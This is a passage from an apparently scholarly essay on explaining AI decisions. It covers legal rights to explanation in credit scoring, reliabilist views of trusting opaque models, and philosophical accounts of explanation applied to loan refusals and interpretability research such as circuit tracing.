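Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR applies mainly to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Vaassen worried that a company could avoid the article by giving a human a token role. The Court of Justice had partly closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

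Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a right to explanation to people whom a decision seriously and adversely affects, if an organisation based the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated. The organisation that uses the system has to provide the explanation, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant it. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved them to December 2027 for systems like credit scoring and August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so people may not be able to rely on it until the new dates.

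French law goes further for decisions by public bodies. Since 2016 citizens have been able to ask how much an algorithm contributed to a decision, which data it used and, where appropriate, how it weighted the factors in their own case. This right also covers algorithms that only assist an official.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender can't just refer to its internal policies or to a low score. The regulation makes no exception for models that are too complex to explain, and the duty applies regardless of what guidance on AI the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issues or withdraws. But according to the official commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" and leave the applicant to guess that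 hers was too short. The lender must name factors it actually scored, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan.

An American lender could therefore send the refused applicant a letter that lists her debt and her length of residence as the reasons. She wouldn't learn that a change in either one would have been enough, and she might spend her savings on clearing the debt a month before her residence became long enough anyway. A European lender that followed the Court's suggestion would tell her that either change would have been enough, but neither lender would have to explain why length of residence should matter.

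### Whether individuals should have to ask

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases there is no such right, because it would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than other ways of securing the same goods. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

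Rarity alone doesn't seem decisive. Few people face a false criminal charge, and that is no argument against the right to a defence. It also matters how bad the mistakes are and how much effort it takes to prevent them. The loan rule takes almost no effort to explain, but an explanation of a large network may require a lot of analysis and still be unreliable. The objection is stronger in that case.

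A more practical objection is that individual rights put the work on the person who has already lost out. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale observe that few people have ever used their right to see the data organisations hold about them, and expect even fewer to ask for explanations. Those who do may find that the inputs and weights reveal no bias, and any remedy will often come too late. The Austrian woman's dispute over a ten-euro contract went through a data-protection authority, the Vienna city authorities and two national courts before the Court of Justice settled what she could ask for.

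Edwards and Veale suggest that people might learn more about a system if many of them used their rights at the same time. The free experts that Vredenburgh proposes could help in a similar way, since an advocate who hears from hundreds of rejected applicants can notice disparities between groups. Such disparities already have consequences under American employment law. As a rule of thumb, officials look for discrimination when one group's hiring rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. If a firm hires 50 out of 100 men and 30 out of 100 women who apply, the women's rate is 60 per cent of the men's, and the firm may have to justify its procedure. Vredenburgh accepts this arrangement for jobs, where one employer's refusal usually matters less, but thinks that a refusal of credit is serious enough that every applicant should get an explanation.

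## Whether reliability can replace explanation

The arguments for a right to explanation concern what institutions owe the people they make decisions about. A doctor who uses a diagnostic network has a different problem, which is whether to believe its output when nobody can explain how the network produced it. Some philosophers think she may believe it, as long as people have tested the network well enough.

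### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses the history of medicine to defend this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists discovered how it relieves pain. They have given lithium to patients with bipolar disorder since the middle of the twentieth century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that because causal knowledge in medicine is often incomplete or mistaken, doctors sensibly rely on evidence that a treatment works. He wants the same standard for AI, with developers carefully testing each system for a specific task, because insisting on explanations could leave patients with less accurate systems.

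A good explanation can also mislead. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs died, against 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate.

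A drug trial, though, measures what happens when doctors give people the drug. Developers usually test a model by comparing its predictions with old records, which doesn't show what happens when doctors act on the predictions. Researchers can run such trials of models too, and London's argument is most convincing where they have.

### What computational reliabilism counts as evidence

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed a general theory of this kind for computer simulations. They start from Humphreys's notion of opacity. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, nobody could believe the result of a large simulation. Durán and Formanek drop that requirement and compare the situation to mathematics, where people prove things about all whole numbers without trying each one.

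They adapt *process reliabilism*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next one will be good, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't. *Computational reliabilism* applies this theory to computer simulations. If a person believes something because of a simulation's result, the belief is justified if the simulation is reliable, even if the person doesn't understand how it works. Philosophers call such a theory externalist, because the justification depends on facts that the believer may be unable to inspect.

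Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks the results against measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which compares models built in different ways. One team simulated an epidemic in Italy both with agents that represented individual people and with a much coarser grid of populations, from the same starting conditions. If two such different models agree, the result is less likely to be an artefact of either.
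- A history of successful and failed uses of the methods involved.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Under traditional reliabilism, a person's belief can be justified even if they have no reason to think that the process behind it is reliable. Durán and Formanek accept this for a simulation's results but not for the tests used to verify the simulation. A researcher who claims that a verification method is reliable has to give reasons. On Durán and Formanek's account, scientists therefore still need reasons, but about how people built and tested the simulation.

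Durán (2026) extends the theory to machine learning in *Beyond Transparency*. In the preprint of that chapter, Durán (2025) sorts the evidence into three types: technical performance, fit with scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by other people, such as debate and attempts to replicate results. He gives no rule for weighing the three types against each other.

### Why a high score is not enough

Durán's example of a system with good technical performance and nothing else is a face classifier. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort people into criminals and non-criminals, using more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC, which means that, given a random photograph from each group, it rates the criminal's as more criminal about 95 times in 100. (Durán reads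 the figure as the share of faces classified correctly, which is a different measure.) When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had evidently detected some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

The random labels couldn't show what that difference was. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out lighting and clothing, but researchers can only rule out cues they have thought of. Durán denies that this network's output justifies anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and Wu and Zhang had no scientific basis for connecting crime with the distance between someone's eyes.

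This verdict fits poorly with his definition of a reliable system as one whose outputs are true most of the time. If the network usually labels people correctly, it seems to qualify, whatever criminologists think. The best way to resolve this is to specify what the output means. The tests may be good evidence that a face resembles the ones in the criminal set, but concluding that the person is a criminal goes far beyond them.

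### The asthma patients

*How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan 2022) retells the best-known case, now about thirty years old, of a model that scored well by using the wrong cue. Medical researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and let the others recover at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But a rule-based model trained on the same records learned the strange rule that patients with asthma had a very low risk of dying. Their risk was low because the hospitals put them straight into intensive care.

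Some invented figures show why ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the problem. Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma. All 100 go into intensive care, and 5 die. Of the other 900, who stay on ordinary wards, 99 die. A model that predicts a risk of 5 per cent for asthma patients and 11 per cent for everyone else matches the records exactly. It will do just as well on next year's records if the hospital keeps treating patients the same way.

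Now the hospital starts sending home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8 per cent. The asthma patients all go home, and without intensive care perhaps 25 of them die instead of 5. Testing the model on more old records beforehand would only have made the developers more confident in it.

A reliabilist can answer that the network had been shown to predict reliably who would die *with the usual care*, but nobody had tested whether it could predict who would die at home. The researchers had assumed that a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Sullivan rightly notes that an especially astute observer might have questioned this assumption without looking inside any model. But the assumption could fail in many ways, and the researchers learned from the asthma rule one way it did.

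They never explained the neural network itself. They inferred that it had probably learned something similar and decided not to use it. So an explanation of one model gave them a good reason to distrust another. It is harder for an explanation to justify trust, because even if all the rules had looked sensible, the researchers would still have needed tests to know whether the predictions were accurate. Durán makes a related point about the face classifier: a network's internal workings can't justify its output, since they produced it. But he allows in a footnote that post hoc explanations might reveal that a network ignores the features that matter scientifically.

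In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) compares reliabilism in medicine with post hoc explanation and models that are interpretable from the start, and finds the interpretable models most promising. The pneumonia case supports this choice, although a hospital would also have to consider how many correct predictions it would lose by using the simpler model.

Networks still pick up wrong cues. In November 2024 Hill, Koback and Schilling reported in *Scientific Reports* that they had trained networks to tell from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks scored 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans on the same AUC measure, where guessing gives 0.5. Knees hold no such information, so the networks must have used other cues that happened to vary with diet. The researchers chose these implausible targets deliberately, as a warning. If they had chosen a medically plausible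 one, readers might have mistaken the same scores for a discovery.

### Different people, warmer seas

Anyone who trusts a model because of its test results assumes that new cases will be like the tested ones. Suppose a lender's model predicts repayment correctly for 95 per cent of employees and 70 per cent of self-employed people. At a branch where nine out of ten applicants are employees, the model is right 92.5 per cent of the time. At a branch where half are self-employed, the same model is right 82.5 per cent of the time. The lender can test each group separately to account for this, but only for groups it has thought to record.

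Durán accepts that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, though Durán notes reports that many claims about it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. These differences gave those doctors little reason to rely on the American results, though they don't prove that Watson was wrong.

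Testing by group doesn't help with conditions that have never occurred. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, describe a network trained to replace a slow part of a climate model. It was highly accurate in tests but failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 kelvin. That is a serious weakness, because people use climate models to study conditions warmer than today's. The philosopher Kawamleh attributes the failure to the network not representing the physical processes that connect the variables. By contrast, AlphaFold2 does well on nearly all proteins partly because the library of known structures for single protein domains was already almost complete, so few new cases differ greatly from its training examples.

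Computational reliabilism provides no general way to determine where a model stops being reliable, as Buijsman and Durán acknowledge. People have to work it out case by case. In the climate example, they would do this better if they knew what the network had learned, so at least here explanation contributes to the evidence of reliability.

### Strange mistakes

Two models can each be wrong once in a hundred cases, yet the mistakes of one can be much easier to catch. If one model makes its mistakes on blurred X-rays, a hospital can ask a doctor to check those. If the other makes them on X-rays that look clear, the hospital won't know which ones to check.

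Learned models make mistakes of the second sort. Someone can alter a few pixels in a photograph of a panda so that a network classifies it as a gibbon, although people see no difference. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) treats these manipulations and the use of wrong cues as errors specific to machine learning, and thinks scientists have trouble anticipating either.

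This matters when a doctor disagrees with a system. Computational reliabilism seems to imply that she should defer to whichever of them is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) finds that this view doesn't yet settle such disagreements. Suppose the doctor and the system each judge whether 100 patients have a disease. Both are right about 78 patients and wrong about 3. The system alone is right about 12 and the doctor alone about 7, so the system is more reliable overall, with 90 correct diagnoses to her 85. If she always defers, she gains 12 correct diagnoses and loses 7. She could do better than either if she could tell which 7 those are, and for this she needs to know something about how the system goes wrong.

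An explanation is one way to find out, but a record of past disagreements may do as well. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) suggests that how well people and a system complement each other should count as evidence of the team's reliability.

Maya Krishnan takes the sceptical position further in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She finds the concept of interpretability unclear and argues that people want it mainly as a means to other aims, which they can usually achieve without it. They can justify relying on a model by testing it, look for discrimination in the training data and the outcomes, and settle disagreements by gathering more evidence. She is largely right about discrimination. In the earlier loan example, the examiner found the disparity between native-born and foreign-born applicants by counting refusals, and the network's weights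 would not have revealed it. The pneumonia case is harder for her, because the outcomes in the records looked fine and people found the problem by reading a rule.

### Tests that depend on other opaque tools

The evidence that a model is reliable can itself be unreliable. Durán and Formanek raise this worry themselves. Suppose a simulation gets its random starting positions from a faulty random-number generator. Its results will be untrustworthy even if it passes every other check. They conclude that a reliable simulation must depend on a chain of reliable processes, and they say they can't determine where the chain ends.

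Developers face a version of this problem when they use one language model to mark another's answers. If 100 out of 1,000 answers are wrong and the marker makes the same mistake on 60 of them, the measured error rate will be 4 per cent instead of 10. Human markers could check a sample, but they would need to be better than both models at the task, and such people may be hard to find when the task is difficult.

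Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three objections. The first is that the things supposed to make a process reliable may not justify beliefs about its results. Good programming practice is desirable, for instance, but it falls well short of a reason to believe a particular diagnosis. The second concerns errors that are themselves opaque. The third is that an instrument's internal features may be indispensable to its reliability. For example, someone who has compared a mercury thermometer's readings with the true temperature a thousand times between 0 and 30 °C has excellent evidence that it works, but nothing in those readings shows that it will fail at about −39 °C, where mercury freezes. Someone who also knows that the thermometer works by the expansion of liquid mercury can predict that failure.

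A purely externalist theory also does little to help a hospital choose between two systems. On such a theory, beliefs based on a reliable system are justified, but the hospital needs to know which system is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism can guide action only if people assess reliability using reasons available to them. They think this typically requires institutions that divide the work. A doctor can't test a network herself, but she can have good reasons to trust a regulator that can.

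### Understanding the world through an opaque model

Besides deciding whether to believe a model's output, scientists often want to use the model to understand the phenomenon it represents. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to such understanding is usually what she calls *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity.

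Her first example is a transparent model, with rules anyone can follow. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent two groups of residents. Any coin with more than 70 per cent of its neighbours from the other group moves to the nearest empty square, until no more moves are needed. The board ends up segregated, even though the coins represent residents who would accept living in a minority. In 1971 nobody had evidence that such preferences were a cause of segregation in real cities, so the model showed only how segregation could come about. Limited evidence for the link arrived some twenty years later, and the model then explained more, although it was no more transparent than before.

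She then compares two opaque networks built in roughly the same way. One distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles. The other is supposed to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and its developers hoped it would support a theory about prenatal hormones. The melanoma network offers some understanding because doctors already have strong evidence that a mole's appearance is medically important, while the orientation network offers much less because the connection between faces and orientation is scientifically controversial. Since the two networks are about equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that opacity can't account for the difference in understanding.

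The argument works as long as people know roughly which features a network uses. Evidence about how moles look would be irrelevant if the melanoma network had learned to recognise the rulers that dermatologists place next to suspicious moles. Sullivan accepts that scientists need to know a model's high-level features, and she thinks existing methods can generally identify them. Whether they can is partly a technical question, and Boge's worry about networks that find patterns nobody has a concept for also applies here.

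### When more is at stake

Sullivan later added that the amount of evidence scientists need depends on the harm a mistake would do. Philosophers of science call this *inductive risk*. People have used theories that read character from faces to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination in much of the world. A scientist should therefore demand more evidence for the face network than for a rival theory without that history. She should also demand more transparency, because the patterns that researchers extract from a trained network may not match what the network does, and misreading it would also do more harm in this case.

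Waiting for an explanation also carries risks. If a hospital waits five years for an explanation before using a network that detects tumours better than its doctors do, some patients will die of tumours the network would have found. High stakes are a reason to gather more evidence of every kind, but they aren't always a reason to wait.

Some decisions also need a kind of reason that accuracy can't provide. Sullivan compares an imaginary model that predicts cancer with COMPAS, a system that officials in the United States have used in sentencing and parole decisions to predict reoffending. Both are opaque, and in her comparison both use people's postcodes. A doctor can reasonably tell a patient that she qualifies for extra screening because cancer is common where she lives, but a judge who refuses a prisoner parole because crime is common where he lives has given him a poor reason, even if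 the statistics are correct. The prisoner can object that the decision should depend on what he himself would do.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that an explanation would have to give the reasons that motivated a decision, which it can't do, while a justification needs only reasons that count in the decision's favour. They conclude that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

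For credit scoring, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) suggests that language models could write up a lender's reasons from the applicant's data and the output of explanation tools. The preprint calls such justifications "seemingly convincing". The word "seemingly" matters because a language model could write equally fluent letters refusing the loan applicant because of her short residence or approving her because of her sufficient income. To justify the refusal, the lender would need evidence that applicants like her repay less often, and an argument that it is acceptable to refuse her on that basis.

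## What counts as an explanation

A refusal letter can be fluent and still explain nothing. Philosophers of science have tried since the 1940s to say what an explanation requires beyond plausible prose. Their theories also apply to the refused loan applicant, who has sufficient income, a debt and a short time at her address (I = 1, D = 0, R = 0), but they differ on what the lender would have to tell her to explain the refusal.

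### Deduction from a law

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from a law. On their *deductive-nomological* account ("nomos" is Greek for law), the premises must be true, the event must follow from them logically, and the argument must need at least one law to work. An explanation of the refusal could look like this:

- The lender approves an application exactly when I ∧ (D ∨ R) is true.
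- For this applicant, I = 1, D = 0 and R = 0.
- Therefore the lender refuses her application.

The lender's rule is law-like enough for this purpose, though it isn't a law of nature. An interpretable model supplies explanations of this form directly. A surrogate model usually doesn't, because its rule is wrong about the original model in some cases, and Hempel required an explanation's premises to be true.

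Not every deduction is an explanation, though. Someone who knows the rule, the applicant's income and the refusal can deduce that she has a debt, but the refusal doesn't explain her debt. A deduction can also include irrelevant facts. In Henry Kyburg's example, someone has put a spell on table salt. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so one can deduce that this salt will dissolve, although the spell has nothing to do with it. Similarly, the lender refuses everyone who has sufficient income, a debt and short residence. The applicant's refusal follows from this, but the deduction makes her sufficient income look like part of the reason.

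Hempel added a statistical version for events that a law makes only probable. Suppose loan officers override the lender's rule in one of twenty cases. On this account, the rule explains the nineteen refusals but not the one approval, because it made that approval unlikely.

### A derivation from every weight

If the lender uses a large network, the law-like premise is the whole network. Someone could derive the refusal by writing down every weight, the applicant's data, and each multiplication and addition. That derivation would meet Hempel's criteria for an explanation, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the refusal.

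Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, accept such a derivation as an explanation. Their example is an 18-layer network from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density. In clinical use, it agreed with expert assessments 90 per cent of the time. To explain one classification, they would list the weights, the connections, the numbers that encode the image and the rule that selects the most probable class.

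They defend this with an "indefeasibility thesis", the claim that making an explanation more complex doesn't make the phenomenon any less explainable. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from five smaller laws that together imply the first. The longer argument is harder to follow, but it is still a deduction. They argue the same for statistical explanations and for two accounts based on causes and mechanisms. They conclude that a more accurate network may be harder to understand but is never harder to explain. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people understand better.

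Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find this distinction rather stipulative. Computer scientists work hard to make networks explainable, which would be odd if every network already were. They also want to understand a model and its behaviour, rather than interpret an explanation they already have. Beisbart and Räz would treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms and define both in terms of understanding.

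The thesis is correct as a point of logic, but it means only that an explanation somebody already has remains an explanation however complex it is. The explanation may still be poor, and the standard for counting as one is very low. Erasmus and colleagues allow that an irrelevant premise, such as the spell on the salt, makes an explanation worse without disqualifying it, so a derivation of the refusal that included the applicant's star sign would still count. If "explainable" means this, telling an applicant that the network is explainable gives her no information she can use.

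Their distinction helps locate the problem. Engineers who own a network have every premise of the derivation but lack a short route from the premises to the conclusion, much like Beisbart's Susan, who had checked every step of a simulation without understanding it. People can certainly possess an explanation before they understand it, as most physics students have found. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that the entire model together with its training data might be a complete explanation of a decision, but no human could comprehend it.

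### What would have changed the decision

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward based explanation on dependence instead of deduction. On his account, an explanation cites factors that the outcome depends on and shows how the outcome would have differed if those factors had been different. The test is an *intervention*, a change to one factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor.

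Suppose a programmer changes only the applicant's debt entry, from 0 to 1, and the lender now approves. The same happens if the programmer changes only her residence entry. If the programmer changes only her income entry, from 1 to 0, the lender still refuses. So her debt and short residence explain the refusal, and her good income doesn't. The account also correctly implies that the refusal doesn't explain her debt, because a manager who overrides the refusal doesn't pay off the debt by doing so.

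Counterfactual explanations give exactly this kind of information. Feature attributions give it only indirectly. Suppose an attribution compares a refused applicant with a reference applicant whose every feature favours approval. It may assign half of the refusal to debt and half to residence, even if clearing the debt alone would get the refused applicant the loan. She could easily conclude that clearing it would get her only halfway there.

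A true answer about the model can still be bad advice. A programmer may find that deleting a debt from a loan application gets it approved, but the applicant has to clear the actual debt. If she does so by selling the van she needs for work, she loses her income and the lender refuses her again. Analysts therefore need to say whether they changed the model's input or the circumstances that the input describes.

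Woodward's account also allows far more explanations than most people would accept. Tiny changes to pixels all over an image can change a network's label from "panda" to "gibbon", so the network's output depends on the exact pixel values. But few people would accept those values as the reason it recognised a panda. Woodward adds that some explanations are deeper or more satisfying than others. Erasmus and colleagues think such virtues make an explanation preferable but don't affect whether something is explainable.

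### Causes or mathematics

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman argues that explanations of machine-learning models are better understood as mathematical than as causal, because a trained model is a mathematical function. The refused applicant's score in the one-unit network is 3 + 0 + 0 = 3, which isn't greater than 3. Nothing causes 3 to be no greater than 3, and the function would return "refuse" for her data even if no computer ever ran it.

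Mathematics can explain things without citing causes. In 1736 Leonhard Euler showed why nobody could walk through Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. Each of the city's four land areas had an odd number of bridges, and such a walk is possible only if at most two areas do. This explanation still lets us answer a what-if question, since it implies that demolishing any one bridge would have made the walk possible. Woodward's idea of dependence therefore applies even to explanations that aren't causal.

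The two small loan networks are a good case for Buijsman's view. Their weights differ, but they give the same decision for every possible applicant because each formula gives "approve" exactly when I ∧ (D ∨ R) is true. A description of the electrical events in two computers running them would leave out this shared rule.

But a refusal is also an event with causes. If a clerk typed in a debt that the applicant doesn't have, the function worked correctly, and she needs an explanation of the clerk's mistake. It seems best to explain the function mathematically and each refusal causally. The two kinds of explanation also need different evidence. Anyone can prove a claim about a small function by checking all the cases, but a claim that clearing debts makes people more likely to repay needs evidence about borrowers.

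### Parts and how they work together

An applicant can know that her debt made the difference without knowing how the network used it. Philosophers called the *new mechanists* hold that explaining something means showing which parts produce it, what each part does and how the parts are organised. Biologists explain protein synthesis this way, with ribosomes and messenger RNA as parts and binding as one of their activities. According to Erasmus and colleagues, a successful explanation of this kind has no gaps or missing parts.

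Suppose the lender's network has an inner unit that switches on when an applicant is debt-free or is a long-term resident. An output unit approves the applicant when she has sufficient income and the inner unit is on. For the refused applicant, the inner unit stays off. If an engineer forces it on and the network then approves her, that is good evidence that the engineer understands what the unit does. The one-unit network makes the same decisions without an inner unit, so nobody could tell the two networks apart by experimenting on the inputs alone.

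This extra knowledge matters when a network receives an unfamiliar input. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't predicted this, and a heatmap that highlighted the label wouldn't have explained why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found units inside CLIP that responded to both images and text. Anyone who knew about those units could have predicted the mistake.

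Kästner and Crook want researchers to study networks the way biologists study organisms. Researchers would break a behaviour down into sub-functions, find the part that performs each one, and use what they learn to build the system up again. Their example is Chris Olah and colleagues' work on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team found a group of units in the network's first five layers that detects curves. Early units detect simple edges, later ones combine the edges into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine these into curves.

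The team also used artificial images of varied colour and fill to rule out the possibility that the units respond only to particular curved objects. One member then followed the team's explanation to set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and this detector responded to images much as the original did. The original has more than 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences describe what they do. Those sentences are a far better explanation than a list of the parameters, although both count as explanations on Erasmus and colleagues' account.

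But curve detection is only a small part of recognising a dog. Kästner and Crook want a "holistic" explanation, which covers the entire functional organisation of a trained model, because they think people need one to anticipate failures in new situations.

### Tracing circuits in a language model

A language model is hard to explain in terms of its individual units, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic dealt with this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) by training a substitute for some of the model's layers. The substitute uses millions of artificial units called *features*, only about a hundred of which are active for any one token. Many features correspond to something people can name, such as being inside an acronym.

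For a given text, the researchers draw a graph of which features affect which others, and how strongly. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and the paths meet at features that promote "DAG".

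The substitute might reach the right answer differently from the original model. To check, the researchers strengthened or weakened features inside the original and watched whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. The changes generally matched the predictions, at least in direction, with some deviations.

The explanation leaves out much of what the model does. With the largest substitute, an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as before for half of a varied set of texts. The researchers had excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary text. For the graph of a single text, they add correction terms for whatever the features miss, and the output matches exactly only because of those terms.

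The graphs also leave out *attention*, the part of a language model that determines which earlier tokens to draw information from. They show that information moved from one token to another but not why. "National" hardly appears in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main effect was on attention. Even with the least influential parts removed, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. When the researchers applied the method to a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the texts they tried.

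### Concepts a model could put into words

Another Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. For each token in the vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a slight change in the activity at one layer would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, then or later, and averaged this over a thousand texts. This gave them a pattern of activity for each token. They call the combinations of a few such patterns the *J-space*.

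One text read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

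A control experiment makes this more convincing. The researchers found the intermediate concept by another method and split its pattern into a small part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the small part changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent for the large part. The latter figure fell to 6 per cent when they prevented the swap from changing the J-space. So the intermediate step seems to work mainly through the small part.

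Some of a model's behaviour doesn't depend on its J-space patterns. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the most active J-space patterns, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but it did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions and judging whether a text was positive or negative.

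The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity. According to Anthropic's summary, it is not involved in most of what a language model does. The 10 per cent isn't comparable with the figures from the circuit work, because it measures activity, while the half of next tokens measures successful imitation and the quarter of texts measures the researchers' satisfaction. None of the three is the share of a model's behaviour that somebody can explain.

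Neither project meets Kästner and Crook's standard. The circuit graphs identify parts and connections, but only for one text at a time, and they leave out how attention works. The J-space experiments show that a concept makes a difference but reveal little about the mechanism that gets from "spider" to 8, which a mechanist would call a gap. The explanation of the curve detector is more complete, but it is a much smaller achievement. Kästner and Crook accept that a partial or fairly abstract explanation can be enough for some purposes, and by that standard both projects have succeeded in explaining particular behaviours.

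They also reply to Boge's worry that people may lack the concepts to describe what a network has learned. They expect researchers to invent new concepts, as biologists have done. The J-space method can't help much with this, since its basic form finds only concepts named by a single token. If a model relies on a pattern that nobody has named, the method will probably miss it.

Suppose a lender used a language model to read applications. Analysts might find the pattern for "debt" in the middle layers just before the model rejects an application, swap it for the pattern for "savings" and get an approval. This would be good evidence that the rejection depended on debt. If the model still rejected the application after the swap, they couldn't conclude that debt was irrelevant, because debt might have affected the decision outside the J-space.

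### Why her and not him

Even a perfect account of the mechanism wouldn't determine what to put in the applicant's letter. Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation answers a why-question, and that a why-question includes a set of alternatives. "Why did the lender refuse her?" might mean why the lender refused her instead of approving her, or why it refused her instead of the man after her in the queue.

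Peter Lipton held that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, one has to cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second. One of his examples is paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and only a few of them. Jones's syphilis explains why he has paresis and Smith, who never had syphilis, doesn't, but it can't explain why Jones has paresis and Doe doesn't, because Doe had syphilis too. Hempel's statistical account couldn't use Jones's syphilis to explain his paresis at all, because paresis is unlikely even in someone with syphilis.

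Now compare the refused applicant with three people who got a loan. All of them have sufficient income.

| Approved applicant | Debt | Residence | Why the lender refused her and not this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | no | short | her debt |
| Carla | yes | long | her short residence |
| Dev | no | long | her debt together with her short residence |

The explanation changes with the comparison, even though her record and the lender's rule are the same in every row. One clerk can cite her debt and another her short residence without contradicting each other, because they are answering different questions. The question of why the lender refused her and not Eva has no answer if it refused Eva too. If she asks why it didn't offer her a smaller loan, the answer may have nothing to do with her, because the lender's system may only be able to approve or refuse.

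Many XAI methods involve a comparison of this kind, whether or not their users notice it. Mattioli and colleagues list counterfactual explanations and explanations by example as answers to "why A and not B?". They also discuss *integrated gradients*, a feature attribution method that adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the actual one. It can explain an input only in relation to the reference. The method attributes the refusal entirely to debt if Ben is the reference input, and entirely to residence if Carla is.

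So whoever chooses the comparison also chooses the answer. A lender that compares every such applicant with someone like Ben will send only true letters but never mention residence, even if long residence is a proxy for birth in the country. A fairer letter would state the comparison and add that long residence would also have been enough.

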